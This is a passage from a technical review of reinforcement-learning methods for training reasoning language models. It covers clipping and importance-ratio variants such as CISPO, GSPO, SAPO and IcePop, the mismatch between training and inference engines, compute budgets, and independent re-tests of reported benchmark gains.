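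In DAPO's own experiments, the same penalty raised the score by 3 points. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* also suggests that length control can help. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained the same 1.5B backbone with several kinds and strengths of length control, and accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. Their runs on this backbone lasted 480 steps, while JustRL's curves separated only after about 2,000, so a penalty might help early and hurt later.

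The form of the penalty may matter too. In *SmartThinker*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) penalize only correct rollouts that exceed an estimated best length for the prompt, rather than every rollout near the limit. They report answers up to 52.6% shorter with higher accuracy.

### Recomputing the token budgets

He and colleagues estimate that JustRL used half as many tokens as ProRL-V2. They multiply the number of steps by the prompts per step, the rollouts per prompt and the maximum length, then double the result for recipes with dynamic sampling because they assume it discards half the rollouts. For JustRL this gives 4,380 × 256 × 8 × 16,000, or 144 billion tokens.

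DeepScaleR used 1,024 rollouts per step. Its stages of 1,040, 480 and about 230 steps come to 8.5, 7.9 and 5.7 billion tokens, or 22 billion in total. The printed figure of 2.2 billion appears to be off by a factor of ten. In the table below, the ProRL-V2 and BroRL rows include the earlier training that each continued. The recomputed figures for both are minimums because they assume 16 rollouts and an 8K limit throughout ProRL, although some stages used more.

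| Recipe | Printed (billions of tokens) | Recomputed | Recomputed, no rollouts discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 2.2 | 22 | 22 |
| ProRL-V2 | 280 | at least 226 | at least 113 |
| BroRL | 680 | at least 627 | at least 313 |
| JustRL | 140 | 144 | 144 |

JustRL uses half as much compute as ProRL-V2 only under the assumption about discarded rollouts. Without that assumption, the two use similar amounts, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The assumption is reasonable for late training, since BroRL's comparison run with 16 rollouts per prompt discarded 59%.

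All these budgets also count every rollout at the maximum length. JustRL's rollouts averaged only 4,000 to 5,000 tokens for most of the run, so it actually generated about 40 billion tokens. Counting this way probably overstates JustRL's budget relative to that of ProRL, which limited rollouts to 8K tokens for most of its training. JustRL generated 9 million rollouts, while ProRL-V2 trained on at least 14 million and generated more than it trained on.

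Comparing GPU time avoids these assumptions. JustRL used 32 GPUs for about 15 days (roughly 11,500 GPU-hours). ProRL's eight runs took 16,000 GPU-hours on faster chips, not counting the additional steps of ProRL-V2. DeepScaleR used a third as many GPU-hours as JustRL but scored ten points lower.

### A controlled test of prompt difficulty

Comparisons between published recipes cannot isolate the effect of prompt selection, because the recipes also differ in data, group size and clipping. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026) varied only the prompts. It followed up a finding by Bauer and colleagues that GRPO could be up to five times as sample-efficient with mixed-difficulty prompts as with easy ones.

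The task was to filter and transform a range of whole numbers and report a result such as a count or a sum. Chaudhry used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 easy prompts, 100 prompts of mixed difficulty, or a curated set of the 73 mixed prompts that the model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. There were three runs for each prompt set, with 19,200 rollouts per run. Chaudhry also fine-tuned the model to imitate its own correct answers to the same prompts. The table gives differences in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

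| Comparison | GRPO, 300 test problems | GRPO, 200 harder problems | Imitation, 300 test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed minus easy | +4.4 (1.1 to 7.9) | −3.0 (−7.3 to 1.2) | +3.7 (0.2 to 7.0) |
| Curated minus mixed | −1.0 (−3.7 to 1.7) | +0.7 (−2.7 to 4.0) | −2.7 (−5.2 to 0.0) |

The advantage of mixed over easy prompts under GRPO is uncertain, even though the interval for the difference on the test problems excludes zero. The three runs on easy prompts ranged from 70.0% to 77.7%, and the difference did not meet the standard Chaudhry had set in advance, which took this spread into account. On the harder problems, easy prompts did better, but many rollouts ran out of tokens, so that result is hard to interpret.

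Curation had no detectable effect on GRPO, even though the curated runs had 37% more rollouts per prompt than the mixed runs. Zero-variance groups already have zero advantage in GRPO, and their share of the mixed runs rose from under 30% to over 60% as the policy improved. A filter applied once before training cannot remove prompts that become too easy later. The experiment covers one synthetic task and one small model, so it does not rule out a benefit from the repeated filtering that POLARIS uses.

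### Whether curricula save compute

If the purpose of a curriculum is to reach a given score sooner, equal final scores do not count against it. The closest test of this is on OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, where QuestA's curriculum averaged 63.8% over the nine tests and JustRL's recipe averaged 64.3%. QuestA took 2,000 steps and JustRL 3,440, each with 2,048 rollouts per step, so the curriculum reached almost the same score with 42% fewer steps.

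He et al. nevertheless estimate that JustRL used 2.4 times less compute than QuestA. Their figure for QuestA counts 32K tokens per rollout, but 8K of those were reserved for the prompt and its hint. Counting only generated text, the maximum is 98 billion tokens for QuestA and 106 billion for JustRL. If dynamic sampling discarded half of QuestA's rollouts, QuestA's maximum doubles to 197 billion, which is more than JustRL's. Neither total includes the work of writing the solutions that supplied the hints.

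An and colleagues used staged length limits in POLARIS for a similar reason, to save compute, but warned that too short a limit in the first stage can do harm. They recommended starting with the longest limit when the budget allows.

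## Importance ratios and numerical mismatch, from June 2025

JustRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 4,380 steps without changing any settings. Laboratories training much larger models often saw runs collapse, meaning that the reward fell and never recovered. Starting in June 2025, they changed how GRPO uses importance ratios, which compare a token's current probability with its probability at sampling. In August, researchers drew attention to a second source of error. The program that generates rollouts and the program that trains on them can give the same token different probabilities, even with the same parameters.

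### Why long answers and mixture-of-experts models strain clipping

GRPO clips each token's importance ratio separately, so it can miss a change spread over a whole answer. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, each with a ratio of 1.001. Every ratio is inside the usual band of 0.8 to 1.2, so clipping does nothing. But the probability of the whole answer has changed by a factor equal to the product of the ratios, $1.001^{1000} \approx 2.72$. With 10,000 tokens, the factor would be about 22,000.

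The product is the exact correction for training on an older policy's answers, but it varies too wildly to use. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show that GRPO's token-by-token ratios amount to a first-order approximation of it. If each ratio is $1 + \delta_t$, then

$$\prod_t (1 + \delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t.$$

The approximation gives 2 instead of 2.72 for the 1,000-token answer, and 11 instead of 22,000 for the 10,000-token answer. For the approximation to stay accurate, the ratios must be closer to 1 in longer answers.

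Long answers also move the ratios away from 1. Because they are slow to generate, laboratories split each large batch across several updates, and each update moves the policy further from the one that generated the answers.

Mixture-of-experts models add a further problem. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A slight change in the parameters can change which experts the router picks, so partly different parameters compute the token's probability. Zheng, Liu and colleagues measured this in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a 48-layer model from Alibaba's Qwen team. After one update, about 10% of the experts active for the same rollout had changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate drastically.

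### CISPO

When the Chinese company MiniMax was training a mixture-of-experts model with 456 billion parameters, GRPO failed to produce long reasoning in early experiments. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) attributes the failure to the clipping of words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", which often begin a change of approach but which the base model rarely chose. Their importance ratios rose quickly, so clipping removed their gradient after the first of 16 updates per batch. DAPO's higher clipping bound helped less in this setup.

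MiniMax's answer, CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization, where IS stands for importance sampling), goes back to the REINFORCE gradient and caps only the weight in front of it:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \text{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\, 1+\epsilon)\big)\, A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}) \right]$$

The symbol sg means that the gradient calculation treats the weight as a constant. The general formula also has a lower bound, which MiniMax switched off. Suppose training raises the probability of "Wait" in a correct answer from 0.01 to 0.03, a ratio of 3. GRPO would give the token no gradient, while CISPO with a cap of 2 would keep raising its probability, but with a weight of 2 instead of 3.

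MiniMax compared the methods by training Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's mathematics problems. CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half the training steps, though this result comes from one model and one set of training curves. The full reinforcement learning run for M1 took three weeks on 512 GPUs, at an estimated rental cost of $534,700.

Even with CISPO, the later parts of some rollouts turned into garbled text as MiniMax raised the length limit from 40K to 80K tokens. Wrong answers were getting longer faster than right ones, so negative gradients accumulated at late positions, an imbalance that averaging over tokens allows. The team changed the averaging, lowered both CISPO's cap and the limit on gradient size, and stopped any rollout after 3,000 consecutive tokens with probabilities above 0.99, a sign of endless repetition.

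### GSPO

In July 2025 the Qwen team took the opposite approach and gave up token ratios altogether. GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) computes one ratio per rollout, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i = \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)} \right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

For the rollout of 1,000 tokens with ratios of 1.001, $s_i$ is 1.001. Every token gets the same weight, and clipping keeps or discards the whole rollout. Random fluctuations in the token ratios cancel out. If half the tokens have a ratio of 1.1 and half have 1/1.1, $s_i$ is exactly 1, while GRPO would weight the first half about 20% more than the second.

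Because averaging shrinks the ratio's range, the Qwen team used a very narrow band, from 0.9997 to 1.0004. The example rollout falls outside this band, so if its answer is right, it contributes no gradient under GSPO, whereas GRPO would use every token. If one token's probability doubles in a correct 1,000-token rollout and the others stay the same, $s_i$ rises to 1.0007, and GSPO discards that rollout too.

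Zheng, Liu and colleagues trained a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with four updates per batch. GSPO scored higher than GRPO on AIME 2024 and two programming tests at the same compute, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. The team had tuned GRPO's clipping bounds and added a fix for expert routing, without which GRPO did not converge properly. GSPO didn't need the fix, and the team used GSPO for its latest Qwen3 models.

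Their theoretical case is weaker than these results. They call GRPO's objective ill-posed because importance weights need many samples from the same distribution, and each context supplies only one token. But a weight applied to one sample is noisy but unbiased, and training averages over many contexts. GSPO's weight isn't an exact correction either. For a 1,000-token response whose exact weight is 2.72, GSPO uses the thousandth root, about 1.001. Five months later, several of the same researchers justified token ratios as a first-order approximation in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*.

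An outside experiment suggests that GSPO works because of the responses its clipping discards. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B using GSPO's clipping with and without the importance weights, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This is unsurprising because GSPO's clipping band is narrow, and multiplying a gradient by a weight such as 1.0003 barely changes it.

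GSPO's lead over GRPO also shrinks in shorter runs. In *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences*, Min, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on seven mathematics tests after training with answers of at most 4,096 tokens. On average, GSPO scored 0.4 points below GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 0.5 above it on a 4-billion one and about 0.6 above it on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Their method, DHPO, averages the token and sequence ratios, giving the token ratio more weight where the policy is uncertain. It beat GRPO by 4.9 points on the largest model. On the smallest, it scored 44.3%, against 43.8% for CISPO and 39.7% for GRPO, so CISPO achieved most of the same gain. *HISPO* (2026) also compromises between token and sequence ratios, using a separate ratio for each segment of an answer.

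### SAPO's soft gate

In November 2025 the Qwen team replaced GSPO's all-or-nothing clipping with a gradual one. SAPO, which Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, multiplies each token's gradient by its ratio $\rho$ and by a gate

$$w = \text{sech}^2\!\left( \tfrac{\tau}{2} (\rho - 1) \right),$$

which is 1 at $\rho = 1$ and falls smoothly on both sides. The temperature $\tau$ sets how fast it falls. The team used 1.0 for tokens with positive advantages and 1.05 for those with negative ones. Lowering one token's probability raises the probabilities of many irrelevant tokens, so they wanted negative updates to fade sooner.

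The table gives the total weight on $A \nabla \log \pi$ under three methods. GRPO uses $\epsilon = 0.2$, and CISPO uses an illustrative cap of 2.

| Ratio | GRPO, right answer | GRPO, wrong answer | CISPO | SAPO, right answer | SAPO, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

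At moderate ratios, SAPO keeps far more of a token's gradient than GRPO does, and about as much as CISPO. The biggest difference is in the bottom row, where a token in a wrong answer has become more probable. GRPO never clips such a token, so a single erratic ratio can multiply its gradient by 5 or more. SAPO nearly removes the token from the update, which may account for much of SAPO's stability.

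Gao and colleagues tested SAPO on the same kind of model as in the GSPO paper and used that paper's settings for the older methods. GSPO and GRPO with the routing fix collapsed early, while SAPO improved for longer and reached higher scores. Four months earlier, the GSPO paper had described training with GSPO as stable throughout. Gao and colleagues accept that every method, including their own, may eventually become unstable.

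Lowering SAPO's temperature for negative advantages from 1.05 to 0.95 caused significant instability, even though it changes the weight at a ratio of 1.5 by only about 1%. The change is larger at extreme ratios, and the weight at a ratio of 5 rises by nearly half. Confirming such a sensitive effect would take repeated runs. *Smooth Gate Functions for Soft Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) tried other gate shapes and also found performance highly sensitive to temperature. One alternative did better on AIME and GSM8K, but MATH500 remained difficult.

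### Limits on how much probability moves

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the ratio is the wrong thing to limit. PPO clips a rise in a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 (a ratio of 100), which moves only about 1% of the probability mass, but allows a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 (a ratio of 0.808), which moves 19%.

Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), limits the absolute change instead. It removes a token's gradient only if the advantage would push the token further from its old probability and

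$$|\pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \mu(a \mid s)| > \delta,$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that generated the rollout. With $\delta = 0.1$, training could continue on the rare token but not on the common one. A more detailed version that tracks the 20 likeliest tokens performed about the same.

To test stability, the team trained the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B backbone on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy on them. Divergence PPO came close, while CISPO and an unclipped policy gradient collapsed. Blocking only the updates that had lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 in a wrong answer was enough to stabilize the unclipped method. Those updates, at most 0.5% of the total, had caused the instability.

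In larger tests on models of up to 30 billion parameters, Divergence PPO learned faster than GRPO and CISPO and stayed stable where they often failed. CISPO's collapse when trained repeatedly on 1,460 solvable problems doesn't show how often it fails under ordinary conditions, because that setup is a stress test. MiniMax used CISPO for a three-week run on a far larger model.

Dynamic Pruning Policy Optimization, from *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), is an unrelated method also called DPPO. It belongs with the prompt filters and doesn't change the importance ratio. It saves compute by randomly skipping prompts and rollouts that are likely to have small advantages. Those at risk of being skipped get a larger weight if they are kept, so the average gradient stays the same. On Qwen3-4B, it made training 2.37 times as fast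 and raised average accuracy by 3.36% over GRPO.

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the uniform $\delta$ in Divergence PPO with a limit that tightens as the earlier part of the answer drifts, because a change early in an answer affects the context of every later token. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats PPO, DAPO and Divergence PPO as special cases of one framework, in which a designer chooses a measure of divergence and a way to estimate it.

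### When two engines disagree about a token

Labs generate rollouts with an inference engine built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with a separate training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The two engines add numbers in different orders and often at different precisions, and these small errors build up through the network's layers.

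Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in a widely adopted blog post that one engine gave certain tokens a probability of 1 while the other gave them 0. Training that looks on-policy is therefore off-policy from the first update.

The gap is tiny for the average token, but it adds up over an answer. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026), which studies student models learning from a teacher, measured a KL divergence of 0.0008 per token between standard vLLM and the training engine. Over 10,000 tokens, the divergence would total 8, so a typical answer would be about 3,000 times as likely under vLLM, which generated it, as under the training engine.

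Zheng, Lin and colleagues separate the two errors by splitting the ratio in two:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{engine mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the sampling policy as the inference engine computes it, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the same policy as the training engine computes it. Suppose the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.010, the training engine gives it 0.014, and a few updates raise that to 0.0154. The mismatch ratio is 0.014/0.010 = 1.4, the staleness ratio is 0.0154/0.014 = 1.1, and the full ratio is their product, 1.54. Many programs recompute probabilities with the training engine and clip only the staleness ratio, so the clipping doesn't account for the mismatch, which is most of the change in this example.

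### Remedies for the mismatch

One approach is to reduce the mismatch between the engines. MiniMax found that the mismatch in M1 kept the reward from growing, and traced most of it to the output layer. Computing that layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation between the two engines' probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99, and the reward began to rise. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes replacing the usual BF16 format with FP16, which is also 16-bit. FP16 keeps three more binary digits, so its rounding errors are about an eighth as large, but it covers a narrower range of values. Other researchers have made the engines match bit for bit, according to *Router Drift Control* (2026). Exact matching usually slows the engines, so laboratories often leave such options off.

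*Truncated importance sampling* corrects the gradient without changing the engines. It multiplies each token's gradient by the mismatch ratio, capped at a maximum. Yao and colleagues found that this improved the training of Qwen2.5-32B compared with no correction, and developers soon added it to verl, OpenRLHF and several other training libraries. According to *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, it also stabilizes training when the inference engine uses low-precision numbers to save time. The correction is partial because it adjusts the probability of the next token but not the probability of having reached that context, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

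*IcePop*, from Inclusion AI's Ling team, drops tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the training and inference engines. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes its use in training Ring-1T, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. IcePop multiplies a token's gradient by its mismatch ratio if the ratio is between 0.5 and 5, and otherwise sets the gradient to zero. A token with probability 0.9 in the training engine and 0.1 in the inference engine has a ratio of 9, so IcePop drops it, while truncated importance sampling would keep it at the maximum weight.

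With plain GRPO, Ring-1T's gradients and the gap between the engines both grew rapidly, and IcePop largely stopped this. On a smaller, 16.8-billion-parameter model, IcePop improved an AIME 2025 score of 63% by more than 14% and scored about 6% higher in relative terms than truncated importance sampling. The team acknowledges that the remaining numerical differences could still cause instability.

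For mixture-of-experts models, developers can also hold the routing constant. *Routing replay* records which experts processed each token and uses the same ones during training. The version that Zheng, Lin and colleagues call R2 replays the training engine's choices, which reduces staleness. R3, from *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), replays the inference engine's choices, which reduces the mismatch as well. Both versions train a policy slightly different from the one that will run later without replay. The recorded choices also go out of date as training changes the router. *PR2* (2026) therefore predicts how the router will change and replays the predicted choices.

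### Disagreements about the cause of collapse

Researchers disagree on whether clipping should use the full ratio or only the staleness part. In a small stress test by Qi and colleagues, Divergence PPO collapsed when they measured its limit from the training engine's recomputed probabilities instead of the inference engine's original ones. They estimate that skipping the recomputation also saves about 25% of training compute. But Zheng, Lin and colleagues clipped against recomputed probabilities in experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model that took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, and they got stable runs when they combined this with routing replay. The verl library supports this approach, with separate policies for sampling, clipping and the update.

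Results on truncated importance sampling also seem to conflict, but the studies used different baselines. Qi and colleagues found that runs collapsed sooner with truncation than with an uncapped correction, whereas Yao and colleagues compared truncation with no correction. Both results can hold if correcting the mismatch helps and capping the correction removes some of the benefit.

In the Ling team's theory of IcePop, the gap between the engines compounds from step to step under certain conditions. But *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the numerical gap stayed roughly constant in three runs per configuration on models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Staleness reinforced itself and caused the collapses. Weighting by the ratio broke this loop only until the weights became so uneven that the effective sample size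 fell below half the actual number. After that, the remedy was to give the inference engine a fresh copy of the policy. Small models without experts may behave differently from Ring-1T, where small numerical differences can also change which experts process a token.

### What laboratories use

The table lists the methods that developers of openly released models reported for training on reasoning tasks.

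| Model | Date | Treatment of importance ratios |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | GRPO with $\epsilon = 10$ in the first round |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | CISPO, with a 32-bit output layer |
| Qwen3 updates | July 2025 | GSPO |
| Ring-1T | October 2025 | GRPO with IcePop |
| Qwen3-VL | November 2025 | SAPO |

All five methods keep GRPO's group baseline and differ mainly in which tokens lose their gradient. Each laboratory found its own method better than the alternatives it tried, so these reports don't establish which is best. Ring-1T scored 93.4% on AIME 2025, against 92.3% for a Qwen3 model with about a quarter as many parameters, but the two models also differ in data, pretraining and much else.

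*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 training frameworks and found that all of them had a mechanism for keeping the sampling and training policies consistent.

### Higher scores or fewer failures

Most of the large gains in these papers come from runs in which the older method collapsed, so their size depends on how long the runs last. Suppose GRPO climbs to 60% by step 1,000 and then collapses to 20%, while a more stable method matches it up to step 1,000 and reaches 70% by step 3,000. Stopping both runs at step 800 would show no gain. Stopping them at step 3,000 would show a gain of 50 points if final scores are compared, or 10 if best scores are compared.

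Some evidence suggests that changing the clipping rule also speeds up learning in runs that do not collapse. CISPO matched DAPO in half as many steps on a dense model. When Qi and colleagues switched off clipping for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward rose substantially faster. Both results suggest that ordinary clipping discards useful gradients from low-probability tokens.

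Laboratories also accept much of the instability in exchange for speed. Zheng, Lin and colleagues found that with one update per batch, the most stable method was the basic policy gradient with a correction for the engine mismatch. They needed clipping and routing replay only when they split each batch into several updates to learn faster. A team that can generate fresh rollouts for every update may not need many of the methods introduced since June 2025.

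## Re-tests of published gains, from April 2025

Most of the gains described so far were reported by the teams that proposed the methods. Starting in April 2025, other researchers re-tested released models under the same conditions and retrained models with one technique at a time. Several gains shrank or disappeared, and others depended on which model was trained.

### How far scores move by chance

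Suppose a model solves 30% of AIME-style problems. If the 30 problems on the test count as a random sample of such problems, a single pass through them has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{30}} \approx 0.084, \text{ or } 8.4 \text{ points.}$$

This figure combines random variation from the choice of test problems and from the tokens the model samples. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of token sampling alone by running DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the starting model for DeepScaleR and many other recipes, ten times on AIME 2024. The model averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. This variation accounts for about a third of the total variance at that score. Averaging many runs removes that third, but the choice of problems still leaves an uncertainty of 6.7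 points. Comparing two models on the same problems cancels part of this uncertainty, because the same problems tend to be hard for both.

Scores also vary between training runs, and several papers measured this by training the same model three times with different random seeds. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), the average score on 14 tests had a standard deviation of 0.3 points across three DAPO runs of a 9-billion-parameter model. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports 1.0 point for a 35-billion-parameter agent that develops machine-learning models. On programming problems, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found less than 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion. *What Broke & Why* reports about 5 points, based on one author's small-budget runs.

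These differences matter a great deal for how many runs a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of $\delta$ points when runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a team needs roughly

$$n = 15.7 \left( \frac{\sigma}{\delta} \right)^2$$

runs of each method. With $\sigma = 5$, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method and detecting a 2-point gain takes 99, as *What Broke & Why* also calculates. With $\sigma = 1$, a 2-point gain takes only four runs, but a half-point gain takes 63.

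Three runs also give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$, as *DyJR* (2026) acknowledges about its own repeats. The true value could plausibly be between half and six times the measured value. The estimate also requires runs that differ, but Li (2026) found in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* that a fault in passing random seeds to the data loader had made supposedly independent runs identical.

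### Which released models kept their gains

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested published models without retraining them. They used the same type of GPU and the same software for every model, chose the best sampling settings for each, and allowed most models 32,768 tokens per answer. They averaged scores over ten runs on AIME and AMC and three runs on the other tests.

The evaluation setup can affect scores as much as the training method does. Changing the sampling temperature shifted some scores by up to 15 points, and running one model on a different computing cluster shifted its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points.

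The table shows results for the backbone and five models that other teams trained from it with reinforcement learning. The last column averages all six mathematics tests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 28.7 | 22.3 | 48.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 48.0 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 50.3 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 51.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 52.9 |
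| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 53.0 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and a third test. In the re-test, the three Open-RS models beat the backbone on AIME 2024 by only 0.2 to 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. DeepScaleR beat it by 8.3 points, a larger share of the 14.3 its developers had reported. DeepScaleR's published AIME 2024 scores range from 37.0% to 43.1%, including a later measurement of 40.2% by the JustRL team.

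Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR made robust gains and that FastCuRL's did not carry over to AIME 2025. Their results support this distinction only weakly, since the average gain over the six tests was 4.5 points for FastCuRL and 4.6 for DeepScaleR. DeepScaleR's clearest advantage is its 8.0-point gain on AIME 2025, but in a separate analysis in the same paper, that gain is 4.4 points, slightly less than FastCuRL's 4.7.

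The paper also supports its case with a chart where the improved models' scores fall within the range of the backbone's individual runs. This comparison makes the gains look weaker than they are, because an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. For example, DeepScaleR's 8.3-point lead on AIME 2024 is about three times its standard error.

Where DeepScaleR improved, it mostly became more reliable at problems its backbone could already solve. On AIME 2024, it gained 9.0 points at pass@1 but only 0.2 at pass@10.

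Reinforcement learning had larger effects on base models, which have had no training on worked reasoning. The Dr. GRPO team's 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model by about 15 points on both MATH500 and OlympiadBench. But its AIME 2024 score fell from the published 43.3% to 28.0% in the re-test. The published score was especially sensitive to chance because it used only one answer per problem. On AIME 2025, which took place after Qwen released the base model, the trained model scored 8.8% and the base model 8.7%.

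Hochlehnert and colleagues interpreted such gaps between the two years as overfitting. They found that models trained to imitate worked solutions from stronger models generalized better to AIME 2025, where the best 7-billion-parameter one scored 41.0%. The comparison favors imitation because imitation depends on having a stronger model to copy.

### Techniques that help only some models

Re-testing a finished model cannot show which part of its training method helped. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, therefore trained models themselves, adding or removing one technique at a time. The Alibaba-led study came out in August 2025 and later appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference.

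The team used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and a tuned version that Alibaba had trained to reason. They assembled easy, medium and hard sets of 5,000 mathematics problems and trained on 1,024 rollouts per step, each normally limited to 8K tokens. Every comparison started from PPO's clipped objective without a critic. The value of most techniques depended on the model or the data.

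| Technique | Helped | Did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-Higher | tuned models | base models, where it sometimes did harm |
| Token average | base models | tuned models, where the rollout average usually did better |
| Overlong filtering | with an 8K limit | much less with a 20K limit |
| Removing the standard deviation | on easy problems | on hard problems, where it made no difference |

Raising the bound with Clip-Higher changed little in the base models because clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens. In a case study, the ordinary bound of 0.2 mostly clipped words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often begin a new line of reasoning. MiniMax had seen something similar with "However" and "Wait". At 0.28, clipping shifted to common words such as "is" and "the".

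This test used the standard deviation of the whole batch, which becomes very small when the policy gets nearly everything right. If 99% of rollouts are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so dividing by it gives each wrong rollout an advantage of about −10. A few mistakes can then dominate the update. On hard problems the rewards stay mixed, and the division causes no problem.

For base models, the team preferred two techniques, the token average and advantages that subtract the group mean but divide by the batch standard deviation. *Lite PPO* combines only these two. It beat both GRPO and the full DAPO bundle on the 4B and 8B base models. On the 4B model, GRPO and DAPO peaked and then collapsed.

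This is good evidence that some models do not need every part of DAPO, but weaker evidence for Lite PPO as a general recipe. The team picked the two techniques because they had worked on these same models and tests, and it did not try the combination on tuned models. Lite PPO also divides by the batch standard deviation, so the team's explanation of the trouble on easy problems seems to apply to it too. The recipe is close to REINFORCE++ with a group baseline, and Jian Hu, the lead author of REINFORCE++, was on the team.

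Some of the advice conflicts with other studies. Ge and colleagues ran each method three times on a smaller Qwen model and found that using each group's own standard deviation worked better than using the batch's. Liu, Liu and colleagues present their results as smoothed curves, and their published configuration lists a single random seed. Training added only about two points to the tuned models, which leaves little room for one technique to beat another. They also report a "scaling law" for the clipping bound, because the 4B model improved steadily as the bound rose to 0.32, the highest value tested. The 8B model did best at 0.28, so the pattern is based on a handful of runs with one model.

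### When random rewards raise scores

All those experiments used Qwen models, as do most papers on these algorithms. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when they were rewarded at random or for wrong answers. Meta's Llama models did not benefit.

A random reward has no connection to the rollout, so it acts like a baseline and adds nothing to the gradient on average. Any consistent improvement must come from another part of training, such as clipping, which treats rising and falling probabilities differently. Such effects can only strengthen behaviors the model already has.

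In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with DAPO on one Qwen and one Llama model. The table gives accuracy in percent on MATH500 and on Operation, a set of puzzles that define new mathematical symbols. The format reward checks only how the model presents its answer.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | Llama-3.1-8B, Operation |
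|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 32.5 | 27.2 | 60.4 |
| Correct | 71.0 | 38.6 | 82.4 | 76.0 |
| Random | 57.5 | 26.8 | 53.6 | 69.2 |
| Wrong answers | 57.0 | 26.4 | 60.8 | 70.0 |
| Format only | 55.3 | 31.5 | 37.2 | 68.8 |

Rewarding correct answers gave the best results in every column, so checking the answer matters. But a reward that didn't depend on whether the answer was right was enough to produce about half of Qwen's 30-point gain on MATH500. This fits the Dr. GRPO team's finding that changing the prompt template alone could move a Qwen model's average by almost 12 points.

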